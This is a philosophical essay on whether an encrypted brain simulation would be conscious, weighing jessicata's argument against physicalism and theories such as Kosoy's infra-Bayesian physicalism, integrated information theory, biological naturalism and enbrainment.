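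Susskind imagines that Alice jumps into a black hole and quickly notices something about its interior that people outside would need exponential time to work out from the boundary description. He concludes that the thesis is false as usually stated, and restricts it to systems that can still communicate with the boundary. The restricted thesis predicts that nobody can efficiently get Alice's discovery out.

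In the version Aaronson came to accept, there is no real black hole. Alice receives a quantum state that describes the boundary of a hypothetical universe, uploads herself to a quantum computer, and has it insert her into that universe and drop her into the black hole there. As with the emails, entering is easy but returning with the answer is hard. Aaronson later noticed that an FHE scheme has a secret key that makes decryption easy, and he could think of nothing comparable for a black hole. The difficulty of returning with the answer is also partly conjecture. According to *Black holes as black boxes* (2026), results support parts of the proposed link between geometry and complexity but are far from establishing how hard the task is.

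### Encrypting everybody

Matt Leifer asked what would happen if everyone on Earth, or at least everyone who wanted to know the answer, joined Alice inside the encryption. They could then talk to her and find out what the emails said, so it would no longer be true that she couldn't tell anybody who cared.

Gottesman replied that even this wouldn't violate the thesis, because the hard problem is decrypting the message, which is different from learning what it says, though the two normally go together. In the toy scheme, decrypting 714 means producing a readable 1. Alice and her friends could discuss the email and print it in their newspapers, but the machine would still contain only numbers like 1,223. The definition of semantic security limits what an efficient observer can work out from the ciphertext, and it doesn't cover people who become part of the ciphertext. Gottesman added that cryptographers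 fairly often discover that a definition of security doesn't mean quite what they thought, and that this instance probably had no practical importance.

His reply seems right, but it makes the thesis depend on who must be able to read the output. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) reaches a similar view from the black-hole case. It suggests that the thesis needs some notion of an observer, and should apply only when two observers can separate, meet again and compare how efficiently they computed. Alice can't make this comparison, because she forgets the answer if she comes back quickly and saves no time if she waits for somebody to decrypt her.

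Gottesman's scenario therefore gives no reason to revise physics. But if encrypted minds know things at all, then, oddly, Alice knows what the emails say even though someone outside who knew the complete physical state of her computer couldn't feasibly work it out.

### From physics to mind without a shortcut

jessicata builds an argument against physicalism on this fact. She already has P, the set of possible physical states of the universe, M, the set of possible mental states, and the function h that supervenience provides from P to M. An element of M describes all the minds in the universe at once. She is mostly interested in their beliefs, such as your belief that there is a wall behind you, and leaves aside what colours look like.

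She now adds R, the set of possible states of reality as a whole. R might contain more than P. If our universe were a simulation, for example, the computer running it would be part of reality but might not be detectable by any physics we could do. Two functions connect the sets:

f : R → P

g : R → M

For any state of reality, f gives the physical state and g gives the mental state. Supervenience requires that two states of reality with the same physical state also have the same mental state, so that

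g(r) = h(f(r)) for every r in R

Whatever else reality contains, then, it can't change what anybody thinks unless it also changes something physical.

Step 10 of her argument is that no efficient procedure computes h. She has already argued that an encrypted mind remains conscious after its key is gone. If so, h must correctly give that mind's beliefs, and anyone who could compute h efficiently could read encrypted data. By "efficient" she means within the computing power that physics allows, which is BQP on the standard view. Step 10 would fail if physics allowed enough computing power to break every FHE scheme.

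For any single machine, a short decryption program with the right 630-bit key written into it can quickly find the hidden beliefs. But h has to work for every possible physical state, including those of machines with other keys, and a program can't contain all of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁸⁹ possible keys. Step 10 is therefore about the lack of a general method that works for every machine.

Step 10 is also less secure if h may use the state of the whole universe. As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of motion are reversible, so a being that knew the present state exactly could in principle simulate events backwards to when the key was generated, then read the key and decrypt the mind. With a quantum computer, this need not take exponential time. When a reader raised reversibility, jessicata answered that the heat from a destroyed key could spread far away or fall into a black hole, and that such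 distant traces can't affect a mind here anyway. Step 10 therefore depends on local supervenience, meaning that the state of the machine and its surroundings must be enough to determine what the mind believes.

She sums up the result as "mind exceeds physics, epistemically". She claims only that a mind can know something that nobody could efficiently derive from physics. Physical facts still fix every mental fact, and h still exists.

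### Three ways for reality to be

Step 11 asks whether it helps to start from reality instead of physics. Reality might have more computing power than physics, as well as more information, so there are two standards of efficiency to consider. Whatever is efficient for physics is also efficient for reality, which leaves three options:

| Option | Is g efficient with the computing power of physics? | Is g efficient with the computing power of reality? |
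|---|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | No | No |
| Reality computes more than physics | No | Yes |
| Reality holds more information than physics | Yes | Yes |

If mind exceeds reality, then even a being that knew everything real and had all of reality's computing power couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted Alice was reading. jessicata finds this unsatisfactory because Alice seems to see real emails, yet it is as if producing what she sees required an enormous extra computation that had nowhere in reality to happen.

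To show that reality could compute more than physics can, she uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can carry out any ordinary computation. Suppose beings evolved in such a grid on one of our computers and encrypted their messages with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. They might have no efficient way to break it using their own physics, but we could break it from outside with a quantum computer. Similarly, whatever underlies our universe could break encryption that nothing inside the universe can.

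Reality might instead hold more information than physics. Besides the number 714 in the machine's memory, there might be a further fact that it stands for a 1. Given supervenience, unlimited computation could recover this fact from physics, but the fact's existence would make the search unnecessary. She compares this loosely to HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life quickly by storing and reusing large blocks of the pattern, while every cell still behaves as the rules require.

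She says she is unsure which option is right. She finds it least intuitive that mind exceeds reality, and thinks it would be dogmatic to be confident of either of the others. She thinks extra computing power has the fewest conceptual problems, because it doesn't require high-level facts to exist in addition to physical ones. But it raises the question of why we live in a universe limited to quantum computing if something stronger was available. She tentatively concludes that one of the other two options is true, and that in either case strict physicalism, on which there is nothing to reality beyond physics, is false.

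### What a physicalist would say

If strict physicalism is true, then R is the same as P, the function f changes nothing, and g is the same function as h. Reality then has exactly the computing power of physics. By step 10, h isn't efficiently computable, so g isn't either, and mind exceeds reality in jessicata's sense. A strict physicalist who accepts encrypted minds is therefore committed to the option jessicata finds least intuitive, and her case against physicalism is no stronger than her case against that option.

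J Bostock, an early commenter on the post, found this option the most intuitive of the three. He saw no reason why something that knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. jessicata replied that the option is about a being that knows all of reality, not only physics. That describes the option correctly, but it doesn't count against a physicalist, who thinks that knowing all of physics is knowing all of reality.

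Bostock also wondered whether an observer who could understand a brain by building a causal model of it might build the same model from the encrypted states, since encryption only maps one set of states onto another. jessicata answered that searching for the right abstractions would be computationally hard, and the security of FHE supports her answer. The observer can easily build a causal model of the ciphertext arithmetic. But they can't read the brain's inputs and outputs or notice when it returns to a similar state, as they could with an unencrypted brain. Any efficient method that recovered the brain's contents anyway would break the encryption.

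Someone else in the discussion tried to show that the same argument would imply that the look of a rainbow goes beyond physics, a conclusion nobody draws. A person looking at a rainbow knows how it appears to them, but even a being with a quantum computer and a complete description of every molecule and light wave couldn't, in general, efficiently compute that appearance.

The rainbow example is weaker than it first seems. Red light in a rainbow reaches the eye at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, and calculating where each part of the light lands on the retina takes a long time, but not exponentially long. Working out how the viewer's brain interprets it would be much harder, but jessicata reasonably asked why it should be infeasible when nothing has been encrypted. She made the same point about turbulence, where the distant future is hard to predict but the present large-scale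 flow is not hard to compute from the positions of the molecules. If she is right, ordinary appearances can be computed efficiently from physics, and the rainbow isn't a counterexample.

The objector's more general point still holds. Whether observers can efficiently reconstruct an appearance is a separate question from whether physics determines it. jessicata was willing to say that appearances in general would exceed physics if they turned out to be as hard to compute as encrypted thoughts, but she didn't want to say this of every fact that is hard to compute. Her example was the digit of Chaitin's omega at the position given by the number of atoms in a table. No program can compute omega's digits in general. The digit is a strange fact about the table, but it needs no special place in reality because nobody observes it. She saw a difficulty only when somebody has access to the fact that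 is hard to compute.

### A robot inside the encryption

Adele Lopez thought consciousness was an unnecessary complication. She proposed a simulated robot in a simulated environment, with sensors and enough simple logic to "know" things about its surroundings. M would then consist of the robot's sensory states. If the whole simulation ran under FHE, the robot might register that a door was open, and people outside couldn't efficiently find that out.

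The robot example shows that step 10 has little to do with experience. jessicata more or less agreed, since she was mainly concerned with beliefs, and elsewhere in the discussion she said that facts about encrypted computations go beyond physics in the same sense even when they aren't mental. Nobody without the key can efficiently work out the total of a company's encrypted accounts, but few people would infer from this that reality contains something besides physics. We could easily say that the total is just a complicated fact about the ciphertexts, and we could say the same about the robot and its door.

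Lopez also doubted that h is unique. Many functions could match physical states to the robot's sensory states, and she would choose among them by the length of the shortest program that computes each. She thought this also removed any worry that mind exceeds reality, because that would be true only under a contrived choice of function. Her criterion can exclude contrived functions for the robot, but the worry remains in the encrypted case. The natural function there searches for the key and then decrypts, which takes only a short program but a long time to compute.

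The robot would support a conclusion about reality only if its access to the door's state mattered in a way that the accounts' total does not. Some people will think that only consciousness could make that difference. If so, Lopez's example gives jessicata a dilemma. Without consciousness, the argument applies to encrypted information in general and seems harmless, but with consciousness, it requires experience inside the encryption, and whether there is any is the original question.

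### An observer who goes inside

Another proposal was to let the observer do what Alice did. Anybody with the public key can encrypt a copy of themselves and have the machine show that copy the states of the hidden mind. jessicata asked whether the observer would need the secret key, and the proposer said the public key is enough. The proposer later worried that the evaluation key alone might not be enough to encrypt new data, though in many schemes the observer could enter as unencrypted 0s and 1s and become encrypted along the way, as Alice could.

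If encrypted minds are conscious, the copy inside would learn in polynomial time what the hidden mind was thinking. This doesn't give an efficient way to compute h, because h must output a readable answer and the copy's report is a ciphertext. But it weakens the claim that no efficient observer can learn the hidden thoughts. That claim would hold only for observers who stay outside or who want to bring the answer back out.

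The proposal for a universe with many minds encrypted under different keys was to repeat the procedure. The copy under the first key encrypts itself again under the second, and so on, until the innermost copy has seen every mind. This works in principle, but the slowdowns multiply, so the time needed grows exponentially with the number of keys. If each layer slowed the computation by a factor of 30,000, ten layers would slow it by a factor of about 6 × 10⁴⁴. Separate copies could each examine one mind with a reasonable amount of computation, but no single copy would know what all the minds were thinking.

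A physicalist can accept that picture, because facts can be inaccessible to an observer and still be physical. *Rethinking quantum information in gravity and fields* (2026) describes a similar situation in physics, in which information can exist in principle but an observer with limited computing resources cannot access it. The observer's abilities help determine which regions of a universe they can access.

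### Does something have to compute the experience?

jessicata's main reason for refusing to let mind exceed reality is that experiences must come from somewhere. If you came across the result of a very hard computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, you would assume that some machine had done the work. She likewise expects some process to produce her experiences, and expects the process to be at least fairly efficient. She grants that not everything real can be efficiently computable, but thinks beliefs are a special case because somebody has access to them.

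Alice's case, however, doesn't require a hard computation. The sender wrote the emails in readable form and encrypted them in a modest number of steps. Alice encrypted herself just as easily, and the machine simulated her reading. Only recovering the contents from the ciphertexts would take exponential time, and nobody has done that. Similarly, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant. An ordinary computer couldn't feasibly recover the primes from the product, but that doesn't show that multiplying them took an enormous amount of hidden work.

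If a machine's memory matched an encrypted brain by chance, there would be no sender. But if that brain knew the solution to a hard puzzle, the match would require at least as much luck as guessing the solution, so nobody would need to explain it by a computation hidden elsewhere in reality.

She could reply that the machine produces only ciphertexts, and that something still has to turn them into Alice's experience of reading. This reply assumes that something must decode a mental state before anyone can have it. Computational functionalists reject that assumption even for an unencrypted simulation. They think the person is conscious because the machine goes through the right states, and that no further process reads those states and supplies the experience. People dispute whether the hidden states of an encrypted run are the right ones, but anyone who has accepted her argument as far as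 step 10 has already granted that they are.

Physicists face a comparable choice over the black-hole dictionary, and many are comfortable with it being inefficient. *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* mentions three options, which closely resemble jessicata's. Physicists can accept an inefficient dictionary, give up the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis, or let the dictionary use more information than the boundary state contains. Susskind accepts that an explicit encoding of the interior exists but would take exponential resources to find. The parallel isn't exact, because both sides of the dictionary are physical descriptions and neither has to produce the other. But it does show that an inefficient translation between two sets of facts isn't normally taken as evidence of a third set.

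The anti-physicalist result therefore rests on the premise that whatever a mind has access to must be efficiently computable from what exists. Neither supervenience nor the security of FHE implies this. A physicalist who rejects the premise can still believe in encrypted minds, and has to give up only the idea that a being with complete physical knowledge and realistic computing power could always tell what everyone was thinking.

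## Theories on which the encrypted run has no experience

Some people who deny that the encrypted simulation has experiences accept that it would be conscious if it ran unencrypted, so they have to explain why encryption makes a difference. Others think that no digital computer becomes conscious by simulating a brain, whether or not the simulation is encrypted.

### Kosoy's argument

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of AI agents, argued in 2022 that encryption does remove experience. In comments under Aaronson's post, she considered Gottesman's case of Alice and the encrypted emails. The argument has four steps:

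1. Alice experiences something if and only if the universe is running the program "Alice" with that experience as input.
2. The universe is running a program if and only if physical history would be different had the program given a different output.
3. What would have been different depends on Alice's model of the world, which combines what she knows about physics and mathematics.
4. Without the key, Alice can't predict how her simulated behaviour would affect the computer's memory. In her model, the memory is more or less random whatever she does.

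Kosoy concluded that Alice shouldn't expect to experience anything inside the encryption, unless perhaps she knows the key or could break the encryption in her own head. Her argument was an informal sketch, but she thought a rigorous proof should be possible. She also suspected, for a similar reason, that observers inside black holes have no experiences.

The third step is needed because a program that adds 17 and 23 gives 40 and could not have given 41. To ask what would have happened if it had given 41, you have to take the position of somebody who doesn't yet know the answer. That person expects a shop's till to print 41 if the sum is 41, so the till is running the sum. A lamp post isn't running it, because they expect the lamp post to look the same whatever the sum is.

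### The bridge transform

Kosoy's argument comes from *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. An infra-Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent uses, and chooses the action with the best worst case across that set. Each of its hypotheses covers both the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, and a procedure called the *bridge transform* determines from a hypothesis which programs the world is running.

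Suppose you don't know whether a program will output 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, a lamp will be red with a probability of 90 per cent and green with a probability of 10 per cent. If it outputs 1, the figures are 20 and 80 per cent. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 20 per cent chance of being red and a 10 per cent chance of being green. That much of its behaviour, 30 per cent in all, needs no connection with the program. The probability that the program isn't running can therefore be as high as 30 per cent, but no higher. In general the limit is

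1 − d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two outputs give to any event. Here the lamp's being red gives the largest difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

A ciphertext from the toy scheme can take the place of the lamp. If you know that the key is 101, you expect the ciphertext to leave an odd remainder when divided by 101 if the hidden bit is 1, and an even remainder if it is 0. No ciphertext fits both, so d is 1 and the program is certainly running. If you don't know the key, you expect the same random-looking numbers whether the hidden bit is 1 or 0, so d is 0 and the program may not be running.

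The original bridge transform could establish that a program was running but never that it wasn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some detail that depended on the program. The theory also required that an agent never prefer fewer running programs to more. Such an agent must regard the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy considered this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

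A 2025 revision removed the requirement by introducing a conservative bridge transform. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which the world runs no more programs than it must. For the lamp, the probability that the program isn't running is then 30 per cent, instead of anything from 0 to 30. For the ciphertext without a key, it is 100 per cent. This fits Kosoy's argument better than the original transform, which would have left open whether the encrypted Alice was running.

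### Whose knowledge counts

The argument depends on the difference between a change in the memory and a change in what Alice expects to find there. In the toy scheme, encrypting a 1 with r = 3 and q = 7 gives 714. If the bit had been 0, the same r and q would have given 713, so the memory would have been different. Alice can know this without the key, because a single ciphertext can't encrypt both 0 and 1, but she doesn't know which numbers go with which bit. By the ordinary meaning of the second step, the universe is running her program, and only the third step changes that conclusion.

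Kosoy's view also makes experience depend on what somebody knows. The key holder's model implies that Alice is running, while Alice's own model of the same machine implies that she isn't. Kosoy can say that Alice's model is what counts for Alice. But Alice could read the secret key once she was inside the simulation. If Kosoy's exception covers what she learns there, a simulation without experience would become conscious by reading the key.

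A defender can reply that every account of running a program has to take somebody's ignorance into account, because the program's output couldn't really have been different. This is a good reply if one has to imagine different mathematics, but the causal account of implementation doesn't require that. On the causal account, what matters is what the machine would have done if its physical state had been different, for example if somebody had replaced 714 with 509, and that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The defender could instead treat the theory as advice about what an agent should expect, since people who know different things may reasonably expect different things. In that case, Alice could reasonably expect no experience and have some anyway.

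On Kosoy's view, the plain run is conscious, since it makes no difference whether a brain or a supercomputer runs the program. Whether the encrypted run is conscious seems to depend on whether anybody decrypts the output. If nobody ever uses a key, Alice was not running on Tuesday. But if somebody prints her words on Friday, she was, because physical history then depends on her program in a way she can predict.

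### Looking for a principled picky theory

Jessicata uses the term "picky quasi-functionalism" for a view that rejects her argument by accepting digital minds but not encrypted ones, even with the key at hand. It is not a worked-out theory. A principled version would have to identify something the encrypted run lacks and give a reason, unrelated to encryption, why experience needs it. Several physical differences between the encrypted and unencrypted runs are candidates.

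Requiring a minimum speed for experience would not separate the encrypted run from the plain one. The encrypted run is much slower on the same computer, but a slow enough computer could run the plain simulation at that speed, and a fast enough one could run the encrypted simulation in real time. It is also hard to see why speed would matter if the simulated surroundings slow down too. Requiring electrical rhythms of a certain frequency would not separate the runs either, because both only calculate those rhythms.

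The encrypted machine follows a fixed schedule, but so does a plain simulator that updates every neuron at every tick. Programmers often write ordinary software this way too, so that nobody can learn a password by timing it. The fixed schedule might still seem more important, because in a brain, what somebody thinks affects which cells become active next. But a theory that required a flexible schedule would deny experience to many plain runs.

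Fixed schedules could even add experience. Suppose a program works out whether someone went through the left door or the right, then simulates the next minute of their life. An unencrypted run simulates only the minute that follows the door they took, but an encrypted run has to simulate a minute for each door, so a functionalist may have to count an extra minute of experience that nobody remembers. A simulator that advances one time step at a time avoids this because the branches it discards are only parts of a neuron's update.

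When ciphertexts are packed, no neuron has its own part of the machine. But the unencrypted program that stored voltages as a sum and a difference had the same problem, and encryption under TFHE avoids it.

The most promising difference, and the one a mechanist would stress, is that no working part of the keyless machine responds to a hidden bit as such. It also matters to functionalists, because they define pain partly by its effects, such as pulling your hand away, and an encrypted pain can't move a real hand without the key.

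But a plain simulation of a person in a simulated room doesn't move a real hand either. If pulling away a simulated hand is enough in the plain run, the picky theorist has to explain why it isn't enough in the encrypted run, where the hidden bits for the pain change the hidden bits for the hand. They could say that an engineer could easily connect a real arm to the plain run, but would need the key to connect one to the encrypted run. This theory is consistent and does single out encryption, but it makes experience depend on how easily something outside the simulation could use the simulated person's states, and it isn't clear why that should matter to the person. It also doesn't quite fit jessicata's description, because an engineer with the key could connect the arm.

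### An argument from ciphertexts with two meanings

Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue against experience in unencrypted simulations too. Their scheme uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Someone who knows two keys can take any two messages and construct one ciphertext that decrypts to the first message under one key and to the second message under the other.

One can do this with the toy scheme if one leaves out the noise, which also makes it insecure. The table shows the remainder under each key, followed by the bit:

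| Ciphertext | Key 101 | Key 103 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,404 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 5,253 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum: 15,657 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Product: 54,652,212 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Both columns follow the rules for XOR and AND. Key 103 failed on 714 and 509 because nobody had designed those numbers for it, but it works on these.

Suppose that one ciphertext hides two videos. Decrypting it with one key shows somebody asking "What is your name?", and decrypting it with another shows a cat playing with yarn. The machine runs a simulated viewer on this ciphertext once. If a simulation has the experience a person would have, and that experience depends only on the program and its input, this single run must be both the experience of hearing the question and that of watching the cat. These are different experiences, so Wegloop and Vach conclude that a simulated mind's experiences, if it has any, are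 not generally like those of a real person.

A functionalist can answer that the run contains two experiences. Wegloop and Vach object that if a computation produces every experience somebody could read into it, then many ordinary physical processes produce vast numbers of experiences. That would follow if there were no limits on the reading, but somebody built this ciphertext to hold both videos, and two short keys quickly recover them. The same isn't true of readings on which a rock has a mind. Wegloop and Vach also point out that their scheme could carry on two video calls at once with no more runs of the encrypted program than one call needs. If the machine gives sensible answers in two conversations, it is not very surprising for it to contain two viewers.

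Their argument therefore gives no strong reason to deny that either run has experience. They also allow that reproducing the physical processes behind an experience, rather than an algorithm, might reproduce the experience.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) locates consciousness in physical processes. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features of experience that they consider self-evident and ask what a physical system needs in order to have them. One of these features is unity. When you see the word "HONEYMOON", you have a single experience of the whole word rather than separate experiences of "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right. A conscious system must similarly be more than a collection of separate parts.

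A simplified example with two switches shows how to measure this. At each tick, each switch takes the other's old position. From the pair's present positions you can work out both old positions, which is 2 bits of information. From one switch's present position you can work out nothing about its own past, so the pair has 2 bits that its parts lack. If each switch kept its own position instead, the pair would still carry 2 bits, but each switch alone would carry 1, so dividing them would lose nothing. IIT's actual measure, Φ, is more complicated but rests on the same idea.

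Φ depends on how the parts of the hardware affect one another. A computer can simulate the two switches without containing any two parts connected as they are. It keeps two numbers in memory, and the processor fetches them, swaps them and writes them back. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay et al., 2024) applies the theory to a small computer and concludes that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience.

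Encrypting the simulation changes the numbers the computer processes but not its wiring. According to IIT, the encrypted run therefore also has almost no experience. The key makes no difference, because on this theory a system's experience exists from its own point of view, independently of outside observers. IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon, so a machine wired like a brain might be conscious. Special hardware built for the encrypted arithmetic would need its own Φ calculation.

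Tononi and Koch argue that behaviour is an unreliable guide to consciousness. A sleepwalker may walk and talk while experiencing little or nothing, and a dreamer may lie still during a vivid experience. On their view, then, the simulated person could say everything a conscious person would say, including that they are conscious, without being conscious. Complexity isn't enough for consciousness either. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, yet people who lose most of it don't complain of any loss of consciousness.

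This is good evidence that the arrangement of nerve cells matters. But researchers know about dreams because people describe them after waking, and they know about the cerebellum because patients with damage to it say their experience hasn't faded. The case for IIT relies on such reports from humans, yet the theory implies that the same reports from a simulation are not evidence of experience. That may be correct, but the human evidence doesn't test it.

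### Irreversibility and copying

Aaronson tentatively proposed a different physical condition in his 2014 talk. A conscious system might have to take part in the arrow of time, which means continually amplifying microscopic events into large-scale records that nobody can undo. It would also have no clean digital layer, meaning that no list of bits would capture everything that matters about the system and so let somebody copy it.

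Ordinary computers give off heat, which is irreversible, so it is largely the condition about the digital layer that excludes them. Engineers design computers so that the jostling of atoms in a transistor doesn't change a stored bit. Anyone can therefore save the plain simulation, copy it and restart it. The encrypted simulation has the same kind of digital layer, and copying its ciphertexts doesn't require the key, so neither run meets the condition.

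The random noise in the ciphertexts does not help, because it consists of numbers that somebody chose during encryption, and they are as easy to copy as any others. After encryption, the machine's calculation can be entirely predictable.

In 2022, a reader asked Aaronson why uploading Alice had to kill her. He answered that it might not, if the scan didn't have to capture molecular detail. At that level, the *no-cloning theorem*, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state, becomes relevant. If his 2014 proposal is right, a coarser scan could leave Alice alive but would miss something her consciousness depends on.

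It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a system should affect whether it feels anything. If neuroscientists found that molecular details never affected people's thoughts, and that a digital scan captured everything else, few people would conclude that no one had ever felt pain. A defender can reply that brains may well have no clean digital layer, so this discovery may never come. The proposal would also settle several puzzles about identity, since no one would have to wonder which of two perfect digital copies was them, but this is a reason to hope that the condition is true rather than much evidence for it.

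### Living bodies

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone is not enough for it. On this view, artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

A connection between consciousness and life rules out experience in the encrypted run only if the connection is close enough. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed connections between consciousness and biology don't settle whether AI could be conscious. It formulates one that would, the *biological requirement*, on which nothing without biological states can be conscious, at least under the actual laws of nature. If this is true, neither the plain run nor the encrypted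 run is conscious, with or without a key. A looser connection makes both less likely to be conscious without ruling out either.

Critics can point out that a detailed enough simulation would also include the body, with its hunger, temperature and heartbeat. A biological naturalist can reply that these processes keep an organism alive, but their simulated versions don't keep the computer running. If the simulated person starves, the computer still runs. This is a real difference between a person and a simulation, but to show that it matters for experience, the biological naturalist still has to explain why only something that can die can have feelings.

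### Dedicated hardware

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, identifies another difference between brains and ordinary computers, which he calls *enbrainment*. A system is enbrained to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. Each piece must do the same job from moment to moment, avoid doing many very different jobs, and work for that system alone. A chip built only to calculate a hash function for Bitcoin mining fits this description well. A public service that generates random numbers fails the last condition because its hardware, though it always does the same job, serves thousands of unrelated users.

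Human brains are fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex handles vision for years and for only one person. In an ordinary computer, the same processor updates every simulated neuron in turn and may run other programs in between. Shiller thinks enbrainment may help explain what counts as really carrying out an algorithm, but he doesn't claim to have shown that consciousness requires it. If consciousness does require it, the simulation on an ordinary computer isn't conscious, whether or not it is encrypted.

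Engineers could build special hardware that gives every simulated neuron its own circuits, either for plain values or for separate ciphertexts under TFHE. Both machines would then be enbrained. A packed run probably wouldn't be, because Shiller excludes systems whose parts are too thoroughly mixed to separate, so the obstacle is again packing rather than secrecy.

A functionalist will ask why it should matter which transistors run the simulation, since moving a simulated neuron's voltage from one memory chip to another changes nothing in the simulated person's thoughts. Shiller answers that dedicated parts may help with the triviality arguments, because lasting components leave less freedom to read a computation into any object. But requiring a short and fast decoding map already limits that freedom, so the triviality arguments alone don't make enbrainment necessary.

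In a stranger and perhaps more persuasive example, Shiller imagines a project that borrows unused brain circuits from sleeping volunteers to carry out one large computation. He finds it hard to say whether this would create a combined mind. Anyone who shares this doubt has some reason to think it matters who or what the hardware belongs to.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table assumes an ordinary digital computer. In the middle column, somebody has the key and uses it to read the output.

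| Theory | Plain run | Encrypted run, key in use | Encrypted run, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Conscious | Apparently conscious | No experience |
| Picky theory: something outside must be able to use the mental states easily | Conscious | Possibly conscious | No experience |
| Wegloop and Vach | No experience like a real person's | The same | The same |
| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Next to none | Next to none |
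| Aaronson's irreversibility condition | No experience | No experience | No experience |
| Biological requirement | No experience | No experience | No experience |
| Enbrainment, if consciousness requires it | No experience | No experience | No experience |

Only the top two theories distinguish the plain run from the encrypted run without a key. Both also make experience depend on whether somebody can access the results. Both therefore have difficulty explaining jessicata's office workers, who finish their papers before anyone decrypts them.
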